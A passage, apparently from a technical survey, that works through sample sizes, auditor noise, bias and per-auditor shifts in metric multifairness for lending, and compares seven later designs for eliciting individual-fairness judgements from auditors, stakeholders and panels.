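This covers both sources of bad luck, an unrepresentative draw of pairs and unlucky answers about them. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances (the "union bound"), so the chance of a miss anywhere in C is at most |C| times as large. It is at most δ if every comparison has at least

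s = (2/t²) · ln(2|C|/δ)

judged pairs. For 1,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and t = 0.05, this is 800 × ln(40,000), or about 8,480. If the smallest comparisons contain 5% of random pairs, the lender needs about 20 times as many pairs in all.

| Comparisons in C | Margin of error t | Judged pairs per comparison | Judged pairs in all, if γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 8,480 | 170,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 14,000 | 280,000 |
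| 1,000 | 0.02 | 53,000 | 1,060,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 87,500 | 1,750,000 |

With the totals in the last column, the smallest comparisons get the required number of pairs on average. Increasing the totals by about 5% would make it very likely that all of these comparisons reach that number.

Making a thousand times as many comparisons requires only 65% more judgements, but narrowing the margin by a factor of 2.5 requires more than six times as many. The number of judgements doesn't depend on the size of the population. At thirty seconds a pair, one person working full-time would take about eight and a half months to make 170,000 judgements, and more than 200 years to judge all the pairs among 10,000 people.

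The learning algorithm needs an estimate of every residual that is accurate to within τ/5, where τ is the slack, so the smallest slack possible with a margin of 0.05 is 0.25. With that slack, the average chances of acceptance for two groups at distance 0 can differ by up to 12.5 percentage points. A slack of 0.1 requires a margin of 0.02, which takes more than a million judgements. The factor of five comes from the paper's choice of threshold and step size. With a threshold just above t and smaller steps, the same argument works for any slack above 2t, but the algorithm takes more iterations.

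Hoeffding's inequality also tends to overstate the number of pairs needed, because it allows for answers that are all either 0 or 2. If the answers in a comparison have a standard deviation of 0.5, a normal approximation gives about 1,650 pairs instead of 8,480. A lender can estimate the standard deviation from the first few hundred answers and use it to decide how many more to collect.

Kim and colleagues' proof uses an exponent of −2st², which is correct for answers with a range of 1. A range of 2 requires four times as many pairs. This doesn't affect their theorem, which leaves out constant factors, but a sample size taken directly from the proof will be too small.

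### Many pairs once, or few pairs repeatedly

Suppose a lender can get 9,000 answers from the auditor for one comparison. It could ask once about each of 9,000 pairs, or ask three times about each of 3,000 pairs and average the three answers for each pair.

Answers vary for two reasons. The true distance differs from pair to pair, with variance V_d, and repeated answers about the same pair differ from each other, with variance V_n. If the lender buys s answers and asks k times about each pair, it judges s/k pairs, and the variance of the overall average is

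(V_d + V_n/k) / (s/k) = (k·V_d + V_n) / s.

Repeating questions makes the estimate of each pair's distance more precise but leaves fewer pairs, and the precision lost from having fewer pairs is always at least as large as the precision gained. Asking about each pair once is therefore best, unless all the pairs have the same distance, in which case k makes no difference. With V_d = 0.16 and V_n = 0.09, the variance is 0.25/s when each pair is asked about once and 0.57/s when each is asked about three times, so asking three times needs 2.28 times as many answers for the same precision.

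This assumes that an answer costs the same whether or not the pair is new. Repeating questions may be worthwhile if new pairs are expensive to prepare, for example because someone has to remove names from two long files. With the same variances, asking about each pair twice is cheaper than asking once only if preparing a pair costs more than about 3.6 times as much as an answer.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove a similar result for test data in *Don't Label Twice*. With a large enough budget, one noisy label on each of many examples identifies the better of two classifiers more reliably than a majority vote of several labels on fewer examples. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons of AI models more reproducible for a fixed budget.

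The disagreement probably comes from what the evaluator measures. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that measures based on the whole spread of opinion about each item needed 40 to 100 responses per item in two of their datasets. A single response can't show that spread. Metric multifairness uses only an average over all the answers, so the case for single answers applies. A lender should still repeat a few hundred questions so that it can tell the auditor's noise from real differences between pairs.

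### Why the number must grow with the collection

To prove that the number of judged pairs must grow at least as fast as log|C|, Kim and colleagues reuse the construction in which a hidden rule marks about half of a group X. Marked people are at distance 0 from everyone in a larger group Y and the rest are at distance 2, but the correct score is 0 for everyone in X and 1 for everyone in Y. This time, each person in X is a string of n zeros and ones, and the hidden rule selects some of the n positions and marks everyone who has an odd number of ones there. Excluding the rule that selects no position, there are 2^n − 1 such rules. For each one, C contains a comparison between the people it marks and all of Y, so n = 20 gives about a million comparisons.

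A judged pair with one person from X and one from Y reveals only whether the person from X is marked. This either halves the number of possible rules or, if earlier answers already implied it, adds nothing. The learner therefore needs n informative answers to identify the rule. If it has k fewer than that, 2^k rules remain possible. To be sure of complying, it must give scores close to 1 to the people marked under any of them:

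| Informative answers missing | Share of X that needs a score close to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 98.4% |

The correct score for all these people is 0, so each missing answer reduces accuracy. With several answers missing, the learner would do about as well by giving everybody the same score.

For a million comparisons, the construction requires about 20 informative answers, compared with 280,000 in the earlier table. The proof uses noise-free answers and fixes the minimum share and the slack, so it covers only the growth with |C|. The other two factors arise because a comparison with share γ appears about once in 1/γ draws, and estimating an average to within t from answers as noisy as coin tosses takes on the order of 1/t² answers.

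### Answers of only 0 or 2

An auditor doesn't have to give precise numbers. Suppose the only possible answers are 0 ("the same") and 2 ("completely different"), and the auditor says 2 with probability d/2. The average answer is then 2 × d/2 = d, so the auditor is unbiased. For the three applicants from the first example, this works as follows:

| Pair | True distance | Chance of the answer 2 | Average answer |
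|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 0.1 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Ada and Cleo | 0.6 | 30% | 0.6 |

Each answer is badly wrong, but the average over many such pairs approaches the correct 0.4. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same sample sizes as before, since it already allows for answers at the two ends of the scale.

A more consistent auditor could do worse. An auditor who always picks the nearer of 0 and 2 says 0 for all three pairs, so the average is 0 however many answers the lender collects. A finer scale reduces the problem. With steps of 0.5, rounding to the nearest step gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.33. The auditor can remove the remaining error by rounding up or down at random. For a distance of 0.1, that means saying 0.5 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise.

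People are unlikely to randomize so carefully by themselves. A panel could produce the same effect if its members disagreed in exactly the right proportions, so that one member in 20 considered Ada and Ben completely different. But there is no obvious reason for disagreement to match the distance so closely.

### Errors about identical people

An unbiased auditor can never make a mistake about identical people, whose distance is 0. Answers can't be negative, so a single positive answer would bias the average upward. Similarly, answers can't exceed 2, so any error about people at distance 2 biases the average downward.

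Pairs at distances close to 0 have nearly the same problem. If two people are at distance 0.02, an unbiased auditor can answer 0.5 or more at most 4% of the time, by Markov's inequality. So the noise has to shrink as people become more similar. An auditor whose answers are typically off by 0.2 at every distance can't be unbiased for both similar and dissimilar pairs.

This matters because metric multifairness protects individuals best in comparisons of very similar people, such as the qualified members of P with those of Q. Suppose an otherwise unbiased auditor who says only 0 or 2 gives the opposite answer by accident 5% of the time. The average answer for a pair is then

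0.95·d + 0.05·(2 − d) = 0.9·d + 0.1.

The auditor's errors average to zero for pairs at a distance of 1, but add 0.1 on average for pairs at a distance of 0. They also average to zero over any set of pairs whose average distance is 1, so an overall check of the auditor might find nothing wrong.

A regulator can measure this error by planting pairs of identical files among the questions. If the auditor answers 2 for 5% of them, the lender can subtract 0.1 from each answer and divide the result by 0.9, which turns 0 into −0.11 and 2 into 2.11. The corrected answers are unbiased at every distance if accidents are equally common for all pairs, but the regulator can't establish that from the planted pairs. A negative distance makes no sense for a single pair, but Kim and colleagues' proof requires only that the answers be bounded and have the right average. The wider range of answers raises the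 required number of pairs by about 23%.

### Bias within a comparison

Now suppose that the auditor's average answer for a pair is d(x,x') + b(x,x'), where the bias b may differ from pair to pair. As the sample grows, the lender's estimate for a comparison S approaches the average of d + b instead of the average of d. The learned predictor therefore satisfies

E_S[ |f(x) − f(x')| ] ≤ E_S[ d(x,x') ] + E_S[ b(x,x') ] + τ.

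Kim and colleagues assume that the auditor's answers are unbiased for every pair, but their guarantee would also hold if every answer were biased, as long as the biases averaged to zero over each comparison in C. This condition is harder to meet as C grows, because narrower comparisons separate pairs whose biases would have canceled.

In this example, an auditor overstates every distance between a member of P and a member of Q by 0.2 but is right about pairs within each group. As before, 80% of P and 40% of Q are qualified, the groups are equally large, and the true distance is 0 between equally qualified people and 1 otherwise. In the last column, the auditor instead understates distances between the groups by 0.2, except for distances of 0, which can't get any smaller.

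| Comparison | True average distance | Cross-group distances overstated | Cross-group distances understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of P with all of Q | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Qualified P with qualified Q | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Pairs within P | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| All pairs | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

With a slack of 0.05, the true distances allow an average gap of 0.05 between the qualified members of P and those of Q, but the first auditor's answers allow a gap of 0.25. A lender could then give qualified members of P a score of 0.5 and those of Q a score of 0.25, which means acceptance chances of 75% and 62.5%. It could also favor Q, since the rule limits only the size of the gap. Judging ten times as many pairs would reduce the margin of error from 0.05 to about 0.016, but it would not correct the systematic error in the auditor's answers.

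When the auditor underestimates distances, nobody is treated less fairly than the rule permits, but the scores distinguish less well between people who will repay and people who won't. The lender who scores purely by qualification, with 0.5 or −0.5, has an average gap of 0.56 between P and Q. The second auditor's answers allow only about 0.50, so the lender has to reduce the difference between qualified and unqualified applicants from 1 to about 0.89.

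Small underestimates can still add up, as they do under the exact rule, but over shorter chains. If γ = 0.01, two groups of equal size must each contain about 7% of the population before C can compare them. A chain of separate groups of this size has at most 14 members, so underestimates of 0.01 at every link reduce the allowed difference between the two ends by at most 0.13.

These two kinds of error are not equally serious for a regulator. If it knows that the bias in a comparison is between 0 and 0.2, it can subtract 0.2 from the estimated average, or use 0 if the result would be negative. This restores the original guarantee, although the limit may be up to 0.2 too strict. The correction seems a sensible precaution for comparisons between groups, but it requires evidence of how large the bias can be, which more answers from the same auditor can't provide.

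### One auditor's answers are not independent

Auditors may also differ in how they use the scale. Suppose each auditor adds a personal shift to all of their answers, negative for strict auditors and positive for lenient ones, and these shifts average zero across all potential auditors. An answer from a randomly chosen auditor is then unbiased. But 1,000 answers from the same auditor are not independent, because they all contain the same shift, and averaging them doesn't remove it.

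Write A for the variance of the shifts and V for the variance of the answers apart from the shifts. If J auditors each judge m pairs in a comparison, the variance of the average answer is

A/J + V/(J·m).

Judging more pairs reduces only the second term. The table shows the standard error of the average, which is the square root of this variance, for 10,000 answers with A = 0.04 (a typical shift of 0.2) and V = 0.25.

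| Auditors | Pairs per auditor | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

With ten auditors, the standard error is still 0.063 even after 100,000 answers. To be 95% sure that the shifts add no more than 0.05 to the error, a lender needs about 62 auditors, even with unlimited pairs. A larger collection doesn't require more auditors as long as they all judge a similar mix of pairs, because the same average shift then affects every comparison.

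Interviewers cause the same problem in surveys by influencing the answers they record. *The anchoring method*, an article on interviewer effects published by Statistics Canada, gives the standard formula. If each interviewer conducts m interviews, the variance of an average is 1 + ρ(m − 1) times as large as it would be with independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between answers given to the same interviewer. For auditors, ρ corresponds to A/(A + V). With 35 interviews each and ρ = 0.03, a typical value according to the article, the variance doubles. The average correlations in nine telephone surveys were lower, between 0.002 and 0.02, but a study of physical measurements found correlations of about 0.3. At 50 interviews each, a correlation of 0.3 multiplies the variance by about 15.

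Auditors probably have more influence than interviewers, because they supply the answers themselves. Each auditor may also judge many more pairs. If 60 auditors judged 200 pairs each, a correlation of only 0.03 between answers from the same auditor would make their 12,000 answers about as informative as 1,700 independent ones for estimating an average distance. In the table's example, the correlation is about 0.14.

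Researchers often overlook the effect. *The anchoring method* cites a review of more than 1,000 publications that used a large American health survey, which found no sign that many of them had accounted for interviewers. The variance of some of the survey's estimates was at least ten times as large as it would otherwise have been. In *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, Zins and Burgard warn that survey planners who mistake interviewer effects for sampling design effects may pay for a larger sample when they need more interviewers. Pandita and colleagues found a similar problem in AI evaluation, using a dataset of social media comments in which the same raters had labeled whole batches of 20. When the analysis accounted for this, detecting a difference between two models required five times as many ratings on some measures and twice as many on others.

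Adding auditors helps only if their estimates are shifted by different amounts. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, argue that a well-chosen panel can mitigate the biases of a single auditor, and that people will agree on a panel more easily than on one person. But if every member overstates the distance between P and Q by 0.2, the panel's average overstates it by 0.2 too, and recruiting more people who share this bias won't reveal it.

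A regulator can avoid part of the problem by defining the true distance as the average judgement of a particular panel. If each pair goes to a randomly chosen member, the answers are independent and unbiased estimates of that average, however much the members disagree. Even ten members are then enough, though the guarantee holds only for their idea of similarity, not the wider public's. Random assignment is essential because if one member judges all the pairs between P and Q, that member's shift affects every comparison between the groups.

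### Groups that the sampled pairs rarely include

The sample sizes above guarantee a margin of 0.05 only for comparisons with at least 5% of the judged pairs. With 170,000 judged pairs and 1,000 comparisons, smaller ones have much wider margins:

| Share of judged pairs | Expected number of pairs | Margin of error t |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,500 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1,700 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 170 | 0.35 |
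| 0.01% | 17 | 1.12 |

An error margin of 1.12 is useless, because a lender could assume an average distance of 1 without asking anyone and be wrong by at most 1.

Suppose a minority makes up 2% of the population, and a regulator wants to compare it with the 5% of people outside it who resemble it most. Only 0.2% of random pairs, or about 340 of the 170,000, belong to this comparison, so the margin is 0.25. If the lender leaves the comparison out of C, metric multifairness doesn't protect the minority against unfavorable treatment relative to these people. If the lender includes it, the estimate may be too high by up to 0.25, which would raise the permitted gap by the same amount.

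The estimates are more precise if the auditor makes no mistakes about very similar people. If all 340 answers are 0, at most about 3% of the answers in the whole comparison can be nonzero, even after allowing for 1,000 comparisons. Since no answer exceeds 2, the average distance is at most about 0.06. A small sample can therefore be enough for the comparisons that protect individuals best, but a few accidental answers of 2 would remove this advantage.

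The more general solution is for the regulator to draw more of the rare pairs, as the access model allows. Raising the share of the minority's comparison from 0.2% to 5% reduces its margin to 0.05 without increasing the total.

The extra pairs also change the broader comparisons that contain them. People who resemble the minority appear in 5% of the pairs between the minority and everyone else when all pairs are equally likely, but in almost 60% once the extra pairs are added. The average distance between the minority and everyone else therefore mostly reflects these similar people. The lender must either compute the average score gap with the same mix of pairs, which changes the meaning of the rule, or give the extra pairs less weight. Reweighting restores the original averages but makes the estimates for the broader comparisons noisier.

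Unanswered questions can cause a similar distortion. Suppose the auditor skips 10% of the pairs between P and Q because they are hard to judge, and the two people in each skipped pair are equally qualified. The average then rises from 0.56 to 0.56/0.9, or 0.62, so the lender overestimates the distance by 0.06 even though every recorded answer is correct. Replacing the skipped pairs with new random ones doesn't help if the auditor skips the same kind of pair again.

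The remedies differ enough that a lender should find out which kind of error it has before it pays for more answers:

| Error in the answers | Effect on metric multifairness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Wider margin, which halves with four times as many pairs | Judge more pairs, once each |
| Coarse answers that are right on average | Same as noise | None beyond a normal sample |
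| Accidental differences between identical people | Larger gaps allowed between similar people | Plant identical pairs and correct the answers |
| Overestimates on average in a comparison | Larger gaps allowed, by the average bias | Subtract the largest plausible bias |
| Underestimates on average in a comparison | Less accurate predictions | Check against pairs with known distances |
| A personal shift in all of one auditor's answers | An error that more pairs don't reduce | Use more auditors and assign pairs at random |
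| A shift that all auditors share | Same as bias | Recruit different auditors or use an outside standard |
| Few judged pairs from a group | Wide margins or no protection | Draw extra pairs and reweight |
| Skipped questions | Bias if the skipped pairs are unusual | Require an answer, however rough |

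## Auditors who answer easier questions, 2018 to 2026

Correcting noise and bias in an auditor's estimates is of little use if the auditor can't give estimates at all. Someone may see at once that a lender has treated Ada and Ben unfairly, and still have no idea whether the distance between them is 0.1 or 0.3. Gillen, Jung and colleagues raised this objection in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018), the same year as Kim and colleagues' proposal. They wanted to use the judgement of a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't express it as a number. Estimates may also get harder to give as the questions go on, because each one must be consistent with all the earlier ones.

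Between 2018 and 2026, researchers proposed seven designs in which the auditor answers easier questions. In most of them, a person's score is their chance of a favorable decision, from 0 to 1.

### Listing every unfair pair

In Gillen and colleagues' design, a lender makes decisions in rounds. Each round, k applicants arrive, and the lender sets each one's chance of getting the only available loan, draws the winner and sees how profitable the loan is. The auditor then lists the pairs of applicants whose chances differ by more than the distance between them, without saying by how much. The list must include every such pair, however small the violation, and no others.

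If the distance could be anything, these reports would reveal nothing about next week's applicants. Gillen and colleagues therefore assume a Mahalanobis distance, which has the form

d(x,x') = ‖Ax − Ax'‖.

The matrix A turns a person's record into a list of numbers, each a weighted sum of the original features, and the distance between two people is the straight-line distance between their lists. If A multiplies income by 0.3 and the number of missed payments by 0.4, two applicants who differ by one unit in each are √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 apart. A weight of zero makes a feature such as postcode irrelevant. The lender knows the distance has this form but doesn't know A.

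A Mahalanobis distance is restrictive because it depends only on the differences between two records. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an employer should treat minority engineers like majority finance graduates, and minority finance graduates like majority engineers. If the only features are group and subject, a Mahalanobis distance that is zero for both of these matches must be zero for every pair of people. To avoid this, the employer would have to add the product of the two features as a third feature, which requires already suspecting that subject means different things in the two groups.

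This form helps because it makes the squared distance a weighted sum of n² unknown numbers, where n is the number of features. The lender guesses the distances between the current applicants and picks the most profitable chances that the guesses allow. If a pair's chances differ by exactly the guessed distance, the lender learns whether the guess was too high from whether the auditor complains. If the gap is smaller than the guess and the auditor doesn't complain, the lender learns nothing, but the guess wasn't limiting profits either.

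Gillen and colleagues prove that the lender exceeds some distance by more than ε in at most O(k²n² · log(n/ε)) rounds, however long the process runs. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, this is about 620 rounds for two applicants per round and five features, and about 720,000 for ten applicants and 30 features. A bank with many features would therefore need a very long horizon to benefit. The second guarantee bounds regret, the total profit lost compared with the best fair choice in every round. If the lender sets ε to about 1/T, regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

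### Comparisons with a representative

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, keeps a few numerical questions but replaces most of them with comparisons, such as "Is Ben closer to Ada or to Cleo?" The method combines the two as follows:

1. Pick one person as the representative.
2. Use comparisons to sort everyone else by distance from the representative.
3. Ask for the numerical distances of the first and last person in the sorted list. If they differ by more than a chosen precision, split the list in half and repeat this step for each half. Otherwise, give everybody in the list the first person's distance.

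Sorting 1,000 people takes fewer than 9,000 comparisons. At a precision of 0.1, the auditor then has to supply 32 numbers if the people's distances from the representative are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and at most 140 however they are spread.

The estimated distance between two people is the difference between their distances from the representative. With Ben as the representative, Ada is at 0.1 and Cleo at 0.5, so the estimate for Ada and Cleo is 0.4, while the true distance is 0.6. With Ada as the representative, the estimate for Ben and Cleo is 0.5, which is the true distance. By the triangle inequality, an estimate never exceeds the true distance, apart from the rounding in step 3. Ilvento calls a distance with this property a submetric. A predictor that is fair according to a submetric is also fair according to the true distance, up to the rounding error, so underestimates reduce its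 accuracy but not its fairness.

Using several representatives can greatly reduce the shortfall between estimated and true distances. With only one, two people equally far from the representative get an estimate of 0, although they may be up to twice that far apart. Ilvento therefore uses several and takes the largest estimate for each pair, which is still not an overestimate. A person is in a dense area if at least a share b of the population lies within a radius ρ of them. With probability 1 − δ, a random set of (1/b) · ln(1/(bδ)) representatives is enough to keep the shortfall below 6ρ for every pair with at least one member in a dense area.

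In Ilvento's illustration, 31% of the points in a square have at least 4% of all points within a radius of 0.1. The formula then requires 155 representatives for 95% certainty, and an estimate can still fall short by 0.6, so a true distance of 0.7 might be estimated as 0.1. Sorting 1,000 people around each of 155 representatives would also take up to 1.4 million comparisons, more than the 499,500 pairs those people form. Ilvento describes the guarantees as conservative and suggests choosing each new representative away from the earlier ones, which would probably require far fewer representatives.

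To cover people outside the sample, Ilvento assumes that an algorithm can learn to predict from someone's record whether they are within a given distance of a representative. The basic method also requires perfectly consistent answers. In a relaxed version, the auditor may answer "too close to call" when differences are small, and the auditor's numbers may be off by up to a fixed amount, even in a biased way. Unlike in metric multifairness, noise doesn't average out, so the possible error in each number carries over into the estimates.

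### Rules that stakeholders state

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019, published 2021) do not use a distance in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*. They ask stakeholders, such as experts or the people affected, to choose one of four answers for a pair A and B: treat them the same, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. A distance is symmetric, so it can't express the two middle answers. But stakeholders can't specify that a gap of 0.1 would be acceptable and a gap of 0.3 would not.

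Stakeholders may contradict each other and even themselves. Let w be the share of stakeholders who demand that x' be treated at least as well as x. The excess is max(0, f(x) − f(x') − τ), where τ is the slack. The average of w times the excess, over all pairs in the questionnaire and counting each pair in both directions, must be at most a limit η.

The paper's example comes from tennis. After an umpire penalized Serena Williams in the 2018 US Open final, James Blake, another player, remarked that he had said worse and not been penalized. Suppose half of the stakeholders want umpires to treat Williams at least as well as Blake, and 70% want them to treat her at least as well as John McEnroe. The chances of lenient treatment are 50% for Williams, 80% for Blake and 90% for McEnroe. Without slack, the average over the six ordered pairs is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4)/6, or about 0.072, slightly above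 a limit of 0.07.

Good treatment of one pair can't make up for bad treatment of another, as it can in metric multifairness. But a severe violation passes if it affects few pairs or if few stakeholders object to it.

To find an accurate classifier that obeys the limit, Jung and colleagues set up a game. One player picks the classifier with the lowest error plus penalties, and the other raises the penalties on demands that the classifier violates. The solution is the average of all the classifiers the first player picked. Each of the first player's moves is a standard classification problem, so existing software can handle it. For 1,000 people, the theorem needs about 7.6 million moves to get within 10 percentage points of the best error rate and within 0.05 of each limit. In experiments with demands from 43 people, the algorithm converged quickly. Stakeholders answer all the questions before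 training starts. Jung and colleagues also prove that accuracy and fairness carry over to new people.

### One complaint per round

In 2020, Bechavod and colleagues also used an auditor who reviews decisions in rounds, but they asked much less of the auditor. If the decisions for any two people differ by more than the distance between them plus τ, the auditor names one such pair, and otherwise reports that there is none. The distance must be symmetric and non-negative, but it needs no formula and may change from round to round.

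They turn the problem into ordinary online learning, in which an algorithm predicts the labels of each round's k people, sees the correct labels and updates. Suppose the auditor names Dina and Eli, and Dina has the higher score. The lender adds C invented copies of Dina with the label 0 and C of Eli with the label 1 to that round's data, then runs a standard learner on all of it. The expected error is f(Dina) on each copy of Dina and 1 − f(Eli) on each copy of Eli, so the copies add C · (f(Dina) − f(Eli) + 1) to the loss. This penalizes the gap between their scores, although nobody has specified the distance between the two people.

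The penalty works because the distance d cancels when the learner is compared with any fixed predictor that is fair in every round with a slightly smaller slack, τ − ε. The learner's gap between Dina and Eli is more than d + τ, and the fair predictor's gap is at most d + τ − ε, so the learner's gap is larger by more than ε. If C is at least (k + 1)/ε, the copies add at least k + 1 more to the learner's loss than to the fair predictor's, and the k real people can reduce this difference by at most k. In each round with a complaint, the learner's loss therefore exceeds the fair predictor's by at least 1. But a good online learner's total loss exceeds that of any fixed predictor by at most an amount proportional to √T, so the number of complaints should be limited to the same order.

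This argument has a gap, which Bechavod and colleagues corrected in 2022. The learner can change its predictor every round, so it might beat every fixed fair predictor in the rounds without complaints and offset that lead with violations in other rounds. The corrected theorem assumes this doesn't happen. Bechavod and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable if applicants are similar from round to round.

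The constants are large here too. With ten applicants per round and ε = 0.1, the lender adds 220 invented applicants to the ten real ones after each complaint. With 1,000 classifiers to choose from, the bound on the number of complaints falls below the number of rounds only after about 100,000 rounds, and below 1% of the rounds after about a billion.

If applicants arrive at random from a fixed population, the lender can also obtain approximate metric-fairness, which allows a small share of unfair pairs, by averaging all T predictors used along the way. Each predictor may be unfair on different pairs, so the average could be slightly unfair on many. But the average can exceed a pair's limit by a further q/T only if at least q of the T predictors were unfair on that pair. Suppose T = 10,000 and each predictor is unfair on 1% of pairs. With q = 1,000, the average exceeds the limit by more than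 0.1 on at most 100/1,000 = 10% of pairs. In general, both the extra slack and the share of unfair pairs shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4). This matches the rate in Rothblum and Yona's theorem, but the learner doesn't have to know the distances.

### Panels that vote

A single auditor's prejudices would shape all of these complaints. Bechavod and Roth's 2022 design therefore uses a panel, with each member applying their own distance. A violation counts if at least a set share of the members object, and that share can be as low as one member or as high as the whole panel.

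Voting gives different results from averaging. The three panel members from the first example put Ada and Ben at distances of 0, 0 and 0.3. Any gap between the two applicants draws at least two objections, so if one or two objections are enough for the panel to object, it acts like a single auditor with a distance of 0. If all three members must object, the distance is 0.3. No threshold produces 0.1, the average that metric multifairness would use. But a majority vote is less sensitive to extreme opinions. If the third member's distance were 0.9, the average would triple, but the majority's verdicts would stay the same.

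Bechavod extended this in 2024 to every monotone rule, meaning one under which an extra objection never cancels a violation. For example, a panel of five might report a violation if its third member objects or if any four members do. For a given pair, a member with a smaller distance objects whenever one with a larger distance does, so only six of the 32 patterns of objections can occur. As the gap grows, members object one after another, and the verdict changes at one member's distance. For each pair, the panel is therefore equivalent to one of its members (or, for trivial rules, to somebody who always or never objects), and the analysis of a single auditor applies.

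However, the members' task may be harder. A member with a veto only has to name one pair, but under other rules members must list every pair they object to. Otherwise, three people who all object to the treatment of Ada and Ben might each name a different pair, and the panel would miss the objection they share.

Bechavod's algorithm replaces the fixed penalty C with one that rises after complaints and drifts down when there are none. Over T rounds, its regret (here, extra wrong predictions compared with the best fair predictor) is of order T^(1/2), and the number of rounds with violations is of order T^(3/4). These rates hold for any sequence of applicants, without the assumption that Bechavod and colleagues had to add. The table shows what the rates alone give for T = 10,000. For the 2020 paper's fast algorithm, it uses Bechavod's later figure, which is worse than the rate claimed in that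 paper.

| Algorithm | Regret | Rounds with violations |
|---|---|---|
| Fast algorithm of Bechavod and colleagues | T^(7/9), or 1,292 | T^(7/9), or 1,292 |
| Bechavod, main version | T^(1/2), or 100 | T^(3/4), or 1,000 |
| Bechavod, balanced version | T^(2/3), or 464 | T^(2/3), or 464 |
| Bechavod, outcomes known only for accepted people | T^(2/3), or 464 | T^(5/6), or 2,154 |

The last row covers a problem Bechavod and Roth brought into this line of work. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

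In the main version, the lender would make about 100 extra errors and treat somebody unfairly in 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds. But these figures leave out factors that depend on the number of applicants, the slack and the class of predictors. With two applicants per round and a slack of 0.1, two of these factors alone multiply the 1,000 by about 34, so the theorem gives no guarantee at 10,000 rounds. The rates are more useful for showing how performance improves. With 16 times as many rounds, there are eight times as many violations, so their frequency halves.

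Bechavod also reduces the computation per round from T runs of a standard learning program to a number of runs that hardly depends on T. With the theorem's constants, a slack of 0.1, ten applicants and 95% certainty, this number is about 97,000 when T is 10,000, so the new method needs fewer runs only beyond roughly 113,000 rounds.

### Comparisons with random mistakes

In May 2026, Olson and colleagues returned to comparisons, but with an auditor who makes mistakes. They ask only "Is i closer to j or to k?" and assume that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons. The chance that the auditor picks k is

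1 / (1 + exp( d²(i,k) − d²(i,j) )).

If j and k are equally far from i, the auditor picks each half the time. If the squared distance to j is larger by 1, the auditor correctly picks k 73% of the time, and if it is larger by 3, 95% of the time. Mistakes are therefore common only when the two distances are similar.

The distance again has the Mahalanobis form, and Olson and colleagues also assume that it depends on only a few weighted sums of the features. Their algorithm looks for the matrix that makes the auditor's answers most likely. It uses gradient descent, which improves the matrix in small steps, but from a bad starting point this could get stuck. The algorithm therefore starts with a rough estimate:

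1. For each person i, it ranks all the others by how far from i the answers put them, which gives approximate squared distances up to a constant.
2. It removes the constants and computes the matrix that best fits these distances.
3. It improves this matrix by gradient descent.

Olson and colleagues prove that after T steps the error in AᵀA, the matrix that determines all the distances, is at most of order e^(−T) + 1/n, where n is now the number of people. The first term soon becomes negligible, but the second shrinks only if the auditor compares more people, and the number of questions in the theorem grows with the cube of n.

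The experiments used two artificial datasets and three real ones, on employment, credit card default and diabetes. For each, Olson and colleagues invented a distance based on three weighted sums, simulated answers to half of all possible questions and ran 200 steps. The estimates came close to the invented distance. The researchers then trained neural networks to be fair according to the estimated distance and measured how much the networks' errors grew when similar people took each person's place. Using the true distance instead of the estimate to define "similar" changed the result by at most 0.6%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the measured ratios were within 1% of the ideal value of 1 and had little room to differ.

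No human answered any of the questions, so the experiments show that the algorithm works if people follow the model, but not whether people do. The number of answers is also a problem. Half of all questions about the 120 people in the artificial datasets is about 840,000, which would take one person more than a year of full-time work at ten seconds each. Judging all 7,140 pairs of the same people numerically would take about 60 hours at thirty seconds each. Fewer comparisons may well be enough in practice, but the experiments don't establish how few.

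The model also does not separate distance from the auditor's consistency. An auditor who makes fewer mistakes gives answers that lead to larger distance estimates, which allow larger score gaps. Somebody still has to make one numerical judgement about how large a gap a given estimated distance permits.

### Choosing between these designs and metric multifairness

| Design | Auditor's task | Errors allowed | Assumption about the distance | Guarantee |
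|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Estimate distances for random pairs | Noise that averages to zero | None | Limited average gap in each large comparison |
| Gillen and colleagues | List all unfair pairs each round | None | Mahalanobis | Few rounds with violations above ε |
| Ilvento | Make comparisons and give a few numbers | Limited errors, in the relaxed version | Triangle inequality, and learnable for new people | Almost no overestimates |
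| Jung and colleagues | State demands about pairs | Contradictions | No distance needed | Small average excess |
| Bechavod and colleagues | Name one unfair pair each round | Changes of opinion between rounds | None | Few rounds with violations, under an extra assumption |
| Bechavod and Roth | Vote on unfair pairs | Disagreement within the panel | None | Few rounds with violations, according to the vote |
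| Bechavod | Vote under any monotone rule | Disagreement within the panel | None | Violations in about T^(3/4) rounds |
| Olson and colleagues | Make comparisons | Random mistakes that fit the model | Mahalanobis with few weighted sums | Estimated distance approaches the true one |

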